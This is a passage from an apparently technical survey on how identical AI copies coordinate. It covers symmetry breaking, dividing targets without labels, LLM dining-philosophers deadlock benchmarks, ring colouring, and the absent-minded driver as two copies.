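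Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, study interchangeable agents, such as copies of one model in the same role. Their exact method tracks only how many agents follow each policy, not which ones. Suppose 12 agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and act twice. Each agent then has eight policies, which gives about 69 billion assignments of policies to agents but only 50,388 possible sets of counts. If everything else is fixed, the running time grows polynomially with the number of agents. The method still scales poorly to long horizons, because the number of policies for each agent grows as fast as before. For two agents, as in the tiger problem, the extra bookkeeping outweighs the savings.

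### Hard in general, easy in a particular case

The complexity results concern methods that must work for every Dec-POMDP, so they do not show that any particular Dec-POMDP is hard. For example, the best policy for the three-step tiger problem can be stated in one sentence.

A problem's size is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Sinha and colleagues tested agents that react only to their latest observation. In a task where two robots push boxes, these agents scored 2,229 over 100 steps, compared with 2,421 for agents with four memory states. In the much smaller tiger problem, the scores were −123 and 152.

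The results also do not predict how well a given team will do. A team can reach a good policy without proof that it is the best, for example if a developer chooses a sensible rule for every copy. Copies can also fail at a problem that is trivial to solve, as the pair at B,B does in the file-format game.

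## Dividing targets without labels: how much a shared policy must lose

In the tiger problem, the agents lose nothing by sharing one policy, because they do best by opening the same door. In many other jobs, the copies need to do different things. If two copies both search the first folder, or both fix the first bug on a list, one copy's work is wasted. How much the copies must lose by sharing a policy depends on what tells them apart and on whether the team gets anything for partial success.

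### Why identical copies stay identical

If several copies run the same deterministic policy and start with the same information, they all take the same first action. If they then all see the same result, they take the same second action, and so on. Messages don't help them act differently, because every copy sends and receives the same ones.

*The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) credits Angluin with proving in 1980 that no deterministic procedure can elect a leader in a network of anonymous computers, which run the same program and have no names. Fokkink, in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, considers a ring of such computers that need not act at the same moment. The ring is symmetric when every computer is in the same state and every link carries the same messages, as is the case at the start. Whenever one computer can take a step, the others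 can take the same step, and once they all have, the ring is symmetric again. The computers may therefore keep returning to symmetry forever, and if one ever declared itself the leader, all the others would too.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes two ways to break the symmetry between computers. If they have unique ID numbers, the one with the lowest number can lead. If they can toss coins, they may get different results, although no fixed number of tosses guarantees this.

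Copies that share a policy can also take different roles if they observe different things. In a chain of three copies, only the middle one has two neighbours, so if all three follow the rule "lead if you have two neighbours", only the middle one leads. Patil and colleagues found that such differences can be enough in practice. In a foraging game where food reappeared at random places, each agent saw different food nearby, and agents with a shared policy did about as well without random ranks as with them.

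### The price of randomness

Suppose two copies must pick different targets out of K, and each independently picks target k with probability pₖ. They collide with probability

Σpₖ² = 1/K + Σ(pₖ − 1/K)².

The last sum is never negative, so the copies collide at least 1/K of the time, and exactly 1/K of the time if they pick uniformly. With eight targets, they choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time.

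Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general version. If N copies draw independently from one distribution, they all choose different targets with probability at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K).

No model, prompt or temperature can exceed this limit while the copies share a distribution. With eight targets, the limit is 66% for three copies and 0.24% for eight copies.

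Now suppose two copies have to clear all eight targets, and a collision wastes the step. If both draw from the same distribution at each step, they finish in the minimum of four steps with probability at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.27. With more than four steps available, they can recover from collisions. Copies that pick uniformly from the remaining targets take 5.7 steps on average and finish within ten steps 98% of the time.

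They can do better still if they remember who took what. Once one copy has taken red and the other blue, their histories differ and can serve as labels. For example, both could follow the rule that whoever took the alphabetically earlier target always takes the first remaining target and the other copy takes the last. The copies then rely on chance only until their first success. They average 4.14 steps, and they would miss a ten-step limit only by colliding seven times in a row, which happens about once in two million attempts.

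Copies that can broadcast random numbers are even more likely to choose different targets. Patil and colleagues prove that n unlabelled copies choosing among n targets can all choose different ones exactly as often as their random numbers all differ. With b random bits each, this probability is the earlier product with K = 2ᵇ. The copies can make K as large as they like by using more bits, however few targets there are. Sixteen copies with 20-bit numbers clash only about once in 8,700 attempts.

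It can be hard for agents to learn to use such numbers. Patil and colleagues also trained three agents that each had to choose a different one of three options. Random choices succeed 3!/3³, or 22%, of the time, and ordinary shared policies did no better. With ranked random numbers, the agents succeeded every time. But with five agents and five options, random choices earn a reward only 3.8% of the time, and training failed even with extra rewards to guide it.

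### When the payoff depends on which copy does what

Randomness is a much poorer substitute for labels if the payoff depends on exactly which copies choose each option. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if every agent in the first half chooses 0 and every agent in the second half chooses 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise.

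If every agent chooses 0 with probability θ, the expected payoff is 2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². This is highest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 2/2ⁿ. The team optimum is 1, so the best shared policy achieves 1/2 of the optimum with two agents, 1/8 with four and about 1/500 with ten.

The payoff falls so steeply because only two particular assignments earn the reward. If any even split earned it, ten copies tossing fair coins would succeed 25% of the time, and a hundred copies 8%. In either version, a one-bit label marking which half each copy belongs to is enough to recover the full payoff.

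### Sixteen copies and sixteen jobs

Overlap hurts a team less when the team gets partial credit for the jobs its members cover. Suppose sixteen copies each choose one of sixteen jobs, and the score is the number of jobs that at least one copy chooses.

| Rule that every copy follows | Jobs covered |
|---|---|
| Take the first job | 1 |
| Pick a job at random | 10.3 on average |
| Take the job that matches your index | 16 |

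If each of the sixteen copies independently picks a job uniformly at random, the chance that none picks a given job is (15/16)¹⁶, or 0.356, so they cover about 10.3 of the sixteen jobs on average. No other shared distribution does better. The copies cover all sixteen jobs only about once in a million attempts, but sharing a policy without labels lowers the average score by only 36%. That loss stays below 1/e, or about 37%, however many copies and jobs there are.

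If the copies can see which jobs remain and pick again at random in a second round, they leave only about 0.3 jobs undone on average.

Real agents can still end up near the first row of the table, as in a compiler project where sixteen Claude agents kept fixing the same bug. That row is not a person-by-person optimum, because any copy could raise the number of jobs done from one to two by switching alone.

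### Diminishing returns guarantee half the optimum

The job-covering team has *diminishing returns*, meaning that a piece of work never adds more to the payoff when teammates have already done more. If, in addition, extra work never lowers the payoff and the payoff is never negative, every deterministic person-by-person optimum earns at least half the team optimum.

Let V(s) be the payoff from the copies' current choices s, and V(s\*) the payoff from the best choices s\*. Let cᵢ be the amount by which the payoff would fall if copy i did nothing. The proof has four steps:

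1. Keep all the current work and add the optimal choices one at a time. The final payoff is at least V(s\*), because extra work never lowers it.
2. By diminishing returns, copy i's optimal choice adds no more here than it would add to the current work of the other copies alone.
3. That amount is at most cᵢ, since otherwise copy i could raise the payoff by switching to its optimal choice.
4. The cᵢ add up to at most V(s). If the copies joined one at a time, each would add at least its cᵢ, because fewer teammates would be there already.

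Putting these together, V(s\*) ≤ V(s) + Σcᵢ ≤ 2V(s).

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) credits Vetta with the original bound, for players who may each have their own payoff. The paper proves that the same bound holds however much the players care about the total, even when they care about nothing else, as in a team.

Their two-agent example shows that the guarantee cannot be higher in general. Agent 1 can do job 1 or job 2, while agent 2 can do job 1 or nothing. When agent 1 does job 1 and agent 2 does nothing, the team completes one job. The total is still one if agent 1 alone switches to job 2, or if agent 2 alone switches to job 1. If both switch, the team completes two jobs, which is the optimum.

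The agents in this example have different options, but N copies with the same options always achieve at least N/(2N − 1) of the optimum, which is 2/3 for two copies. This is because the copy that contributes least adds at most V(s)/N and could make any of the optimal choices itself, so none of those choices can add more than that copy already does.

Two copies can achieve as little as 2/3 of the best possible coverage even when neither can improve it by switching alone. Suppose each picks one of four checklists, which cover items {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. If they use the two short lists, they check four items. A copy that switches alone to a long list leaves the total at four. If both switch to different long lists, they check all six.

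Chen and colleagues proved that the guarantee of half also covers randomised equilibria. This makes it useful for training, because Emmons and colleagues showed that when the copies are interchangeable, every local optimum among shared policies is an equilibrium. With diminishing returns, a shared policy at a local optimum therefore earns at least half of what labelled copies could earn. Private observations don't weaken the guarantee for copies that act once, because the four steps still hold when averaged over everything the copies might observe.

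Without diminishing returns, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. In the game with two winning assignments, if four or more agents all choose 0, they earn nothing, and no agent can change that alone. Chen and colleagues also analyse players who share the cost of facilities. Suppose a team pays for each server its members use, and one server costs 1 while another costs 1,000. If all members use the expensive server, a member who switches alone adds 1 to the bill, because the team still has to pay for the expensive one.

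Designers can raise the guarantee by rewarding agents individually. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) cites a proof by Gairing that well-designed individual payoffs guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum in covering games, and that no design guarantees more. In the example with two jobs, if two agents on the same job split the credit equally, agent 2 gains by joining job 1. Agent 1 then gains by moving to job 2, and the team reaches its optimum.

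### Two copies of Qwen and eight targets

Yuan and colleagues built DivvyBench to test how well copies of a language model divide work. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B face eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. At each step, both choose a target simultaneously and cannot exchange messages. In one setting, a copy takes a target only if the other chose a different one, so the copies must split up. In another, they take a target only if both choose it, so they must meet. A mixed setting has four targets of each kind.

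Both copies see every target and know which kind it is. Their prompts are identical except that one copy is the "Leader" and the other the "Follower". An episode succeeds only if the copies clear all eight targets within ten steps. Yuan and colleagues ran 150 episodes in each setting.

| Method | Must split | Must meet | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Predicting the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
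| Dividing by scene and role | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

Plain reasoning did worse on split targets than one copy working alone, which would clear them in eight steps. It also did far worse than uniform random picks, which would succeed 98% of the time, so randomness can't explain the result. Local information can't explain it either, because both copies see the whole scene. Neither can the use of one policy, because a single policy can use the labels to finish in four steps.

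The copies followed a poor policy that wasn't an equilibrium, because when two copies keep colliding, either could help the team by choosing something else on its own.

### Why predicting a copy does not separate it from you

In the second method, each copy predicts its partner's next choice and picks the best reply. Suppose red is the obvious first choice. The copies have almost the same prompt, so each predicts that the other will take red, and both choose blue. If both think one level further, they collide on the next ball instead.

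The copies' predictions fit this account. When the copies had to split up, they predicted their partner's choice correctly 34% of the time on the first step and 31% afterwards, so seeing the partner's past moves did not help. When they had to meet, they were right more than 90% of the time, but plain reasoning already worked well in that case.

Even a wrong prediction can help copies that need to split up, as long as random sampling leads them to different choices. Such differences hurt copies that need to meet, as when several targets seem equally obvious and each copy breaks the tie in its own way. Two prediction methods that were more elaborate did worse than the simple one in both settings, succeeding 68.7% and 66.0% of the time when the copies had to split up, and 72.0% and 62.0% when they had to meet.

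The third method has each copy work out a division of labour from what both can see. The prompt first has the copy decide whether the work already belongs to particular agents. If it doesn't, the copy classifies each target by whether it needs one copy or both, then applies a rule to the targets in a common order. Both copies take the first target that needs both of them, and they divide the targets that need only one according to their roles. In one episode with both kinds of target, both copies began with the red ball. Once only balls that needed one copy remained, the Leader took the orange ball and the Follower took the purple one.

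Much of this convention comes from the prompt. The results show that copies can apply a general rule to different scenes, but they are weaker evidence that copies would invent one themselves. Removing the instructions for classifying targets lowered success to 83.3% when the copies had to split up, 76.0% when they had to meet, and 18.0% in the mixed setting.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the same instructions to copies that predicted their partner. This raised success on split targets from 72.7% to 88.7%, but lowered it on shared targets from 86.7% to 68.7%. The copies had the common rule but still based their final choices on separate predictions.

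### A label needs a rule, and a rule needs a label

At temperature 0, a model always chooses its most probable output. In tests with coloured balls at this setting, copies using plain reasoning never completed an episode that required them to split up, with or without the labels "Leader" and "Follower". Labels make a better shared policy possible, but the copies still have to use them to divide the balls, and the word "Leader" doesn't specify which balls the leader should take.

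A good rule without labels also fails. With the scene-based method, Yuan and colleagues varied only the labels and the temperature. Success on targets that the copies had to split was:

| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The last two rows contain the same single bit of information, so at temperature 0 the wording mattered too. When the copies had to meet, they succeeded every time in all nine conditions.

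The first row also shows that temperature is a poor source of randomness. Unlabelled copies could have succeeded 98% of the time by picking uniformly, but they succeeded only 11.3% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling at this temperature draws from the model's own distribution over targets, which may be far from uniform. If a model chooses one target 80% of the time, two copies collide at least 64% of the time. Using a random number from outside the model to pick the target would avoid this problem.

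(Perfectly identical copies at temperature 0 would never have made any progress on these targets. The unlabelled copies still took something on about a fifth of their steps, perhaps because of small numerical differences in how the model ran.)

Showing the copies the same targets in different orders can separate them by accident. When one copy saw the list reversed, plain reasoning's success rate on split targets rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, because each copy tended to start at the top of its own list. For the same reason, its success rate on shared targets fell from 96.7% to zero. The scene-based method still succeeded 99.3% of the time on split targets and 93.3% on shared ones. Its copies often sorted the names alphabetically, which gave them a common order again.

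### Other models and larger teams

The scene-based method's success rate averaged at least 98% across the three settings on each of the four models that Yuan and colleagues tried. Results for plain reasoning depended heavily on the model. On split targets, plain reasoning succeeded 92.7% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B, more than twice its rate with the main Qwen model.

Pairing different models can help, but only if both are capable. Replacing one of the two main Qwen copies with Gemma-4-26B raised the score for predicting the partner from an average of 71.1% to 83.8%. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B instead, the score fell to 66.2%. The scene-based method scored 100% with Gemma and 98.2% with Qwen3.5-9B.

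Different instructions can also act as a label that separates two copies of one model. When one copy used plain reasoning and the other predicted its partner, they averaged 89.1%. Pairs that both used plain reasoning averaged 64.7%, and pairs that both predicted averaged 71.1%.

Yuan and colleagues also increased the team from two copies to five. When all the copies had to choose the same target, every method except the scene-based one did worse as the team grew. If each copy chooses the right target 95% of the time, two copies meet on it in 90% of steps but five copies in 77%. When the copies had to split up, the other methods showed no common trend, because a collision between two copies does not stop the rest from taking targets. The scene-based method stayed near 100% in every setting.

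A second test used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents share a kitchen for 50 steps and only one can use a station at a time. Yuan and colleagues removed the action that let agents send requests to each other. The agents delivered 2.41 dishes on average with plain reasoning, 3.09 when they predicted their partner and 3.67 with the scene-based method. (The same paper also tests groups that harvest a shared resource, but each agent there keeps what it takes, so they are not a team.)

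The scene-based method's advantage over prediction largely disappeared when the predicting agents received the same instructions about roles and tasks. Relative to plain reasoning at each difficulty level, they then delivered 1.66 times as many dishes, compared with 1.67 for the scene-based method. The Chef and Assistant roles suggest who should work at which station, and the recipe fixes the order of the steps, so together they provide much of the division that copies have to work out themselves for a table of coloured balls.

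## Dining philosophers played by language models: deadlock among identical agents

Two copies that pick the same coloured ball waste one step and can try again. But copies can get stuck permanently when each holds something that another needs. In *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (1971), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated this problem with five philosophers at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. The philosophers represent programs running at the same time, and the forks represent anything that only one program can use at a time, such as a printer.

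### How five identical philosophers get stuck

Suppose all five follow the same program: take the left fork, take the right fork, eat, then put both down. If a fork is missing, they wait for it. If all five get hungry at once, this happens:

| Philosopher | First takes | Then needs | Which is in the hands of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fork 0 | fork 1 | philosopher 1 |
| 1 | fork 1 | fork 2 | philosopher 2 |
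| 2 | fork 2 | fork 3 | philosopher 3 |
| 3 | fork 3 | fork 4 | philosopher 4 |
| 4 | fork 4 | fork 0 | philosopher 0 |

Everyone waits for the neighbour on the right, and nobody ever eats. Dijkstra called this a "deadly embrace". The usual name today is *deadlock*.

If every philosopher holds exactly one fork, either all hold their left fork or all hold their right. For example, if philosopher 0 holds its left fork, which is also philosopher 4's right fork, then philosopher 4 must hold its own left fork, and so on around the table. Deadlock is therefore impossible if one philosopher always picks up its left fork first and another always picks up its right fork first.

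### The classical remedies

One remedy is to number the forks and have every philosopher take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. Philosophers 0 to 3 then start on the left, while philosopher 4, who sits between forks 4 and 0, starts on the right. This has the same effect as telling one philosopher to reverse the usual order, but all five can follow the same rule because the fork numbers distinguish their positions.

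Dijkstra's solution uses a shared record of who is hungry and who is eating. A hungry philosopher gets both forks together once neither neighbour is eating. This prevents deadlock, but a philosopher can starve if the neighbours on either side keep eating in turn.

If the philosophers have no numbers and no common record, no deterministic rule that they all share can guarantee a meal, for the same reason that identical computers cannot elect a leader. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, solved the problem with coin tosses. Each hungry philosopher:

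1. tosses a coin to choose the left or right fork;
2. waits until that fork is free and takes it;
3. takes the other fork and eats if it is free, and otherwise puts the first fork down and tosses again.

Without the last step, five philosophers would each toss once and hold on to their first fork, and one time in 16 they would all pick the same side and deadlock. With it, the probability of a permanent deadlock is zero, even if an adversary who knows every past toss decides who moves next. An individual philosopher may still starve.

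The method can be slow. According to *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for the PRISM tool for checking probabilistic systems, Lynch, Saias and Segala proved a bound for philosophers who never wait more than one time unit for a turn. If somebody is hungry, there is at least a 1/8 chance that somebody starts eating within 13 time units, so the average wait until somebody starts eating is at most 104 units. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) show in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that the method fails when forks and philosophers can be connected in any pattern.

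### Five copies at the table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of one language model play the philosophers. At each of up to 30 steps, all five simultaneously choose whether to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what they hold or wait. Each sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free. If two reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. The goals in the prompt are to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, so the copies are a team.

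| Model | Episodes | Deadlock | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 30 | 13% | 5–30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 48–86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 74–97% |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models. Four of the five clearly do worse than random play, but GPT-5.2 may not. Newer models have since superseded all five.

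GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok averaged about 0.45 meals per step, compared with 0.30 for random play. But this average covers only the steps played before an episode ended, so it does not account for the meals a team missed after an early deadlock.

In one episode with three copies of GPT-5.2, all three took their right forks at the same step, and each explained that a consistent order would help. The classical remedy is to order the forks themselves, but taking the right fork first sends each philosopher to a different fork, so all three deadlocked immediately.

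Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Two players had to choose the same lever out of five, but each saw the levers numbered differently. In the model's reasoning, exactly one player should follow the other, because if both copied the other's last choice, they would keep swapping. Its rule was to start with lever 1, then follow if the other player's lever had a higher number than its own, and otherwise stay.

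Suppose both players use this rule and start on different levers. Each sees itself on lever 1 and the other on a higher number, so each moves to the other's lever. Each now sees the other on lever 1, so both stay and they never match. The rule works only if both players number the levers the same way.

### What brought Gemini's deadlocks down

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with 20 episodes for each:

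| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt with no stated goals | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to delay at random | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a fork order | 0% | 0.73 |
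| Ten philosophers | 10% | 1.11 |

A condition with no deadlocks in 20 episodes could still have a true deadlock rate as high as 16%, so the differences between 0% and 5% mean little. Meal counts differed more. Copies that delayed at random avoided deadlock but ate slightly less than random players because they spent so much time waiting.

Some of the prompts contain the answer. The fork-order prompt instructs even-numbered philosophers to start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left, which makes both deadlocked arrangements impossible. The random-delay prompt states that everyone grabbing at once causes deadlock. Even the prompt to predict the neighbours suggests waiting if everyone seems likely to grab. As with the scene-based prompts for dividing targets, success with these prompts is weak evidence that copies would find a convention themselves.

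Ten philosophers may have deadlocked less often than five without reasoning any better. Deadlock requires all of them to hold forks on the same side at once, and if they act independently, doubling their number roughly squares the chance of that. If five philosophers have a 7.4% risk of deadlock at each of 30 steps, they deadlock in 90% of episodes. Ten would have a risk of about 0.5% per step and deadlock in 15% of episodes. The same effect may explain why three copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked 95% of the time, far more often than five copies did.

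### Why messages have to come before the action

In the one-round condition, each philosopher sends a message together with its action, so its neighbours read the message after it has acted. With these late messages, deadlock rose from 25% to 65% for GPT-5.2 and from 77% to 93% for Llama, and fell from 70% to 60% for Grok. GPT-5.2's actions matched its stated intentions only 29% of the time.

With three or five rounds, the philosophers talk before they act, which changes both the timing and the number of messages. Hasan and BusiReddyGari did not test a single round of discussion before acting, so the separate effects of timing and number are unknown.

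Copies might need more than one round because they first have to discover a difference between them, then agree on what to do about it. In *AgentsNet* (2025), an o4-mini agent that had to choose a different colour from its neighbours sent them the message "PRIORITY: 42" and asked for their numbers. The agents could use the ranking only after exchanging numbers.

One round of messages can be enough if everyone should do the same thing. In a Stag Hunt, cooperation pays best if all players cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than if they had not. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% in groups of four different models. A player who hears "stag" knows to choose stag, but a philosopher who hears that both neighbours will take their left forks still does not know which philosopher should act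 differently.

### Could one philosopher have ended the deadlock?

Suppose all five philosophers hold their left forks, and philosopher 2 releases fork 2 and then waits. Philosopher 1 already has fork 1, so it can take fork 2 and eat. Philosopher 2 has raised the number of meals by changing only its own behaviour, so the deadlock was not person-by-person optimal.

Releasing a fork helps only if philosopher 1 takes it. If the other four would keep waiting whatever happened, releasing it would achieve nothing. The deadlock would then be a person-by-person optimum in which no one eats again, and two philosophers would have to change their behavior together to end it.

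DPBench cannot show which kind of deadlock the models were in, because it ends an episode as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, on the assumption that nobody would release one. Even random players lose episodes this way, although if all five chose evenly among the four actions, at least one would release a fork at the next step 76% of the time.

A single philosopher can also prevent the deadlock before it forms. If four philosophers take their left forks and the fifth waits for a step, its left neighbour can take the unused fork and eat. So the rule "take your left fork, then take your right fork when you can" is not person-by-person optimal when all five follow it, because any one of them could improve the outcome by deviating alone. But adding "wait one step first" to the shared prompt would only delay the deadlock, since all five would wait together.

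Neither local information nor the shared policy explains the deadlocks. The fork-order prompt gave every copy the same instructions and no extra view of the table, yet the Gemini copies ate 22 meals in every 30-step episode without a deadlock.

In another version of the test, where the philosophers took turns and saw each other's moves, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama never deadlocked, but Claude did in 60% of episodes and Grok in 25%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute these deadlocks to a habit of waiting, and DPBench counts episodes that time out this way as deadlocks. Everyone waiting is not an equilibrium either, because one philosopher can pick up both forks and eat while the others wait.

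### Newer models, and a reward that discourages the first meal

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), by the same two researchers, tests newer models under different rules. They ran 30 episodes per model, each with five rounds, and every philosopher took one turn per round, in random order. A meal took three turns, two to pick up the forks and one to eat, so each philosopher could eat at most once per episode, for a maximum of five meals.

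| Model | Deadlock | Meals per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 | 0.13 |

Turns make deadlock easy to avoid without labels or coin tosses. Copies could all follow the rule "pick up a first fork only if both are free". The last philosopher without a fork would see that a neighbour had already taken one, and would leave the other on the table. Each philosopher's prompt reports the state of both forks at its turn, so GPT-5.4 had the information it needed. (The prompt tells each philosopher to eat as many meals as possible and does not mention the group's total, so the copies may not have seen themselves as a team.)

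The reward itself can discourage eating. It gives 1 point for avoiding deadlock and 0.02 per meal, and subtracts 0.3 times the variance in meals between philosophers and a small penalty for idle turns. If only one philosopher eats a meal, the reward gains 0.02 for the meal but loses 0.048 for the inequality. Ignoring the idle penalty, the reward rises only if at least four of the five eat. An outcome in which no philosopher ever eats and none deadlocks is therefore person-by-person optimal under this reward, even though one meal each would add 0.1.

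Mistral came close to that state. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this reward, and the final version ate 0.2 meals per episode, fewer than the original. One training run is not enough to tell whether the reward caused the drop.

### Two colours on an odd ring

In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) studied copies that can recover from collisions. Agents form a ring of 3, 5 or 11, and each repeatedly chooses one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. On a ring with an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbours must match. All agents start with the same colour and choose simultaneously. If they all switch to the other colour to differ from their neighbours, they all match again, and this can repeat forever.

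This loop is not person-by-person optimal. On a ring of five, if one agent keeps its colour while the other four switch, the number of matching pairs falls from five to three.

Each agent sees its neighbours' past colours and keeps private notes from one step to the next. Parsaee and colleagues ran each setting five times, with 15 steps per run. A score of 0 means there were as many matching pairs as at the start, and 100 means there was only the one unavoidable matching pair throughout.

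| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Random colours | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| Simple program that updates 30% of the time | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini also failed to escape the loop. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped, but on the two smaller rings it scored barely better than choosing colours at random. It was more clearly better than random choice at keeping a good colouring once it found one. It increased the number of matching pairs in at most 1.3% of steps, compared with 13% to 33% for random choice.

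The o3 agents' notes began with a rule to avoid their neighbours' colours. After seeing the loop, some agents added a rule to wait one turn before switching, and later added rules to track which colours had worked. If all of them had started waiting at the same step, the loop would have continued. In one run on the ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept switching, and at the next step only one pair of neighbours had matching colours. The differences between the agents' notes broke the symmetry between them, as coin tosses could have. In *RELIC* (2026), programs that a language model wrote for a similar colouring task break symmetry with supplied random numbers, so that only some of the agents in similar positions move at once.

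Each prompt also gave the agent its own ID number and its neighbours'. In a small trial on the ring of three, GPT-5.1 used these IDs to write a rule that if everyone keeps matching, the agent with the smallest ID switches and the others stay. This rule reaches the optimum on that ring in one step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached the optimum within 20 steps, though Gemini was unstable afterwards.

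Parsaee and colleagues also gave o3's final notes to o3-mini, which had always failed on the ring of three. With the notes, o3-mini escaped the loop in two of three trials.

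## Telling a copy that its partner is a copy

GPT-5.1 solved the colouring problem on the ring of three by writing one rule for all three agents. Most of the other agents described so far chose only their own next move. A copy that knows its partners are copies can decide in either way:

- It can *choose an act*: treat what the other copies do as fixed, and pick the best reply.
- It can *choose a policy*: assume that every copy will follow whatever rule it adopts, and pick the rule with the best result.

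Suppose the two copies in the file-format game have settled on B,B. A copy that chooses an act stays with B, because switching alone would lower the score from 6 to 0. A copy that chooses a policy compares 10 for "always A" with 6 for "always B", and switches. If both copies reason this way, they move to A,A immediately.

The second method depends on the partner switching too. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as this copy with probability r, and otherwise stays with B. Choosing A then earns 10r on average and choosing B earns 6, so A is better only if r is above 60%. Two instances may well be that similar if their prompts are identical, but may not be if their prompts differ.

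Choosing a policy helps less when the copies have to act differently. After a dropped call, for example, one copy should call back while the other waits. The best policy may be for each to toss a coin, but both can still make the same choice because they lack a label that assigns them different roles, and they can't supply one by reasoning.

Ties are another problem, as they were for the players choosing among three equally good colours. If a third format, C, were exactly as good as A, each copy would also have to guess how its partner breaks the tie. If each copy tossed its own coin to choose between A and C, they would get 5 on average, less than the 6 from B.

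### The absent-minded driver as two copies

A well-known puzzle about memory is also a problem about identical team members. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and missing both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the two exits apart or remember having passed one.

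They also mention Isbell's 1957 reading, in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organisation whose agents have the same interests, act at different moments and receive simple instructions. On this reading, one copy of a model waits at each intersection. Both copies have the same prompt, and neither knows which intersection it is at. The second copy acts only if the first continues.

If each copy continues with probability p, the expected payoff is

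4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1, and tossing a fair coin earns 1.25.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that the problem should be modelled so that no decision-maker can meet the same situation twice on one trip. This leads to a game between two agents, each equally likely to come first. Separate names would help these agents even if they still did not know their positions:

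| What the copies can use | Best plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Their positions | The first continues and the second exits | 4 |
| Names, but not positions | One always continues and the other always exits | 2 |
| One policy, with randomising | Each continues with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| One policy, no randomising | Both continue | 1 |

Not knowing their positions therefore lowers the payoff by 2, and sharing one policy lowers it by another 2/3. The policy in the third row is an equilibrium, like the best shared policy for the two taxis.

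### What a copy at an intersection should believe

Suppose both copies continue with probability 2/3, and one of them is now at an intersection. Over many trips, a copy reaches the first intersection every time and the second two-thirds of the time. Three-fifths of all visits are therefore to the first intersection, so the copy assigns probability 3/5 to being there.

If the copy exits, it earns 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. If it continues from the first intersection, the other copy exits one time in three, so the average payoff is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. Continuing from the second intersection earns 1. The average for continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the copy has no reason to depart from the plan.

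The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it averages over visits to intersections instead of over trips. Trips that pass the first intersection are worth more on average, and they count twice because they contain two visits. The driver gets no new information on reaching an intersection, since they were certain to reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, point out that forgetting can change probabilities in this way even when a person learns nothing new.

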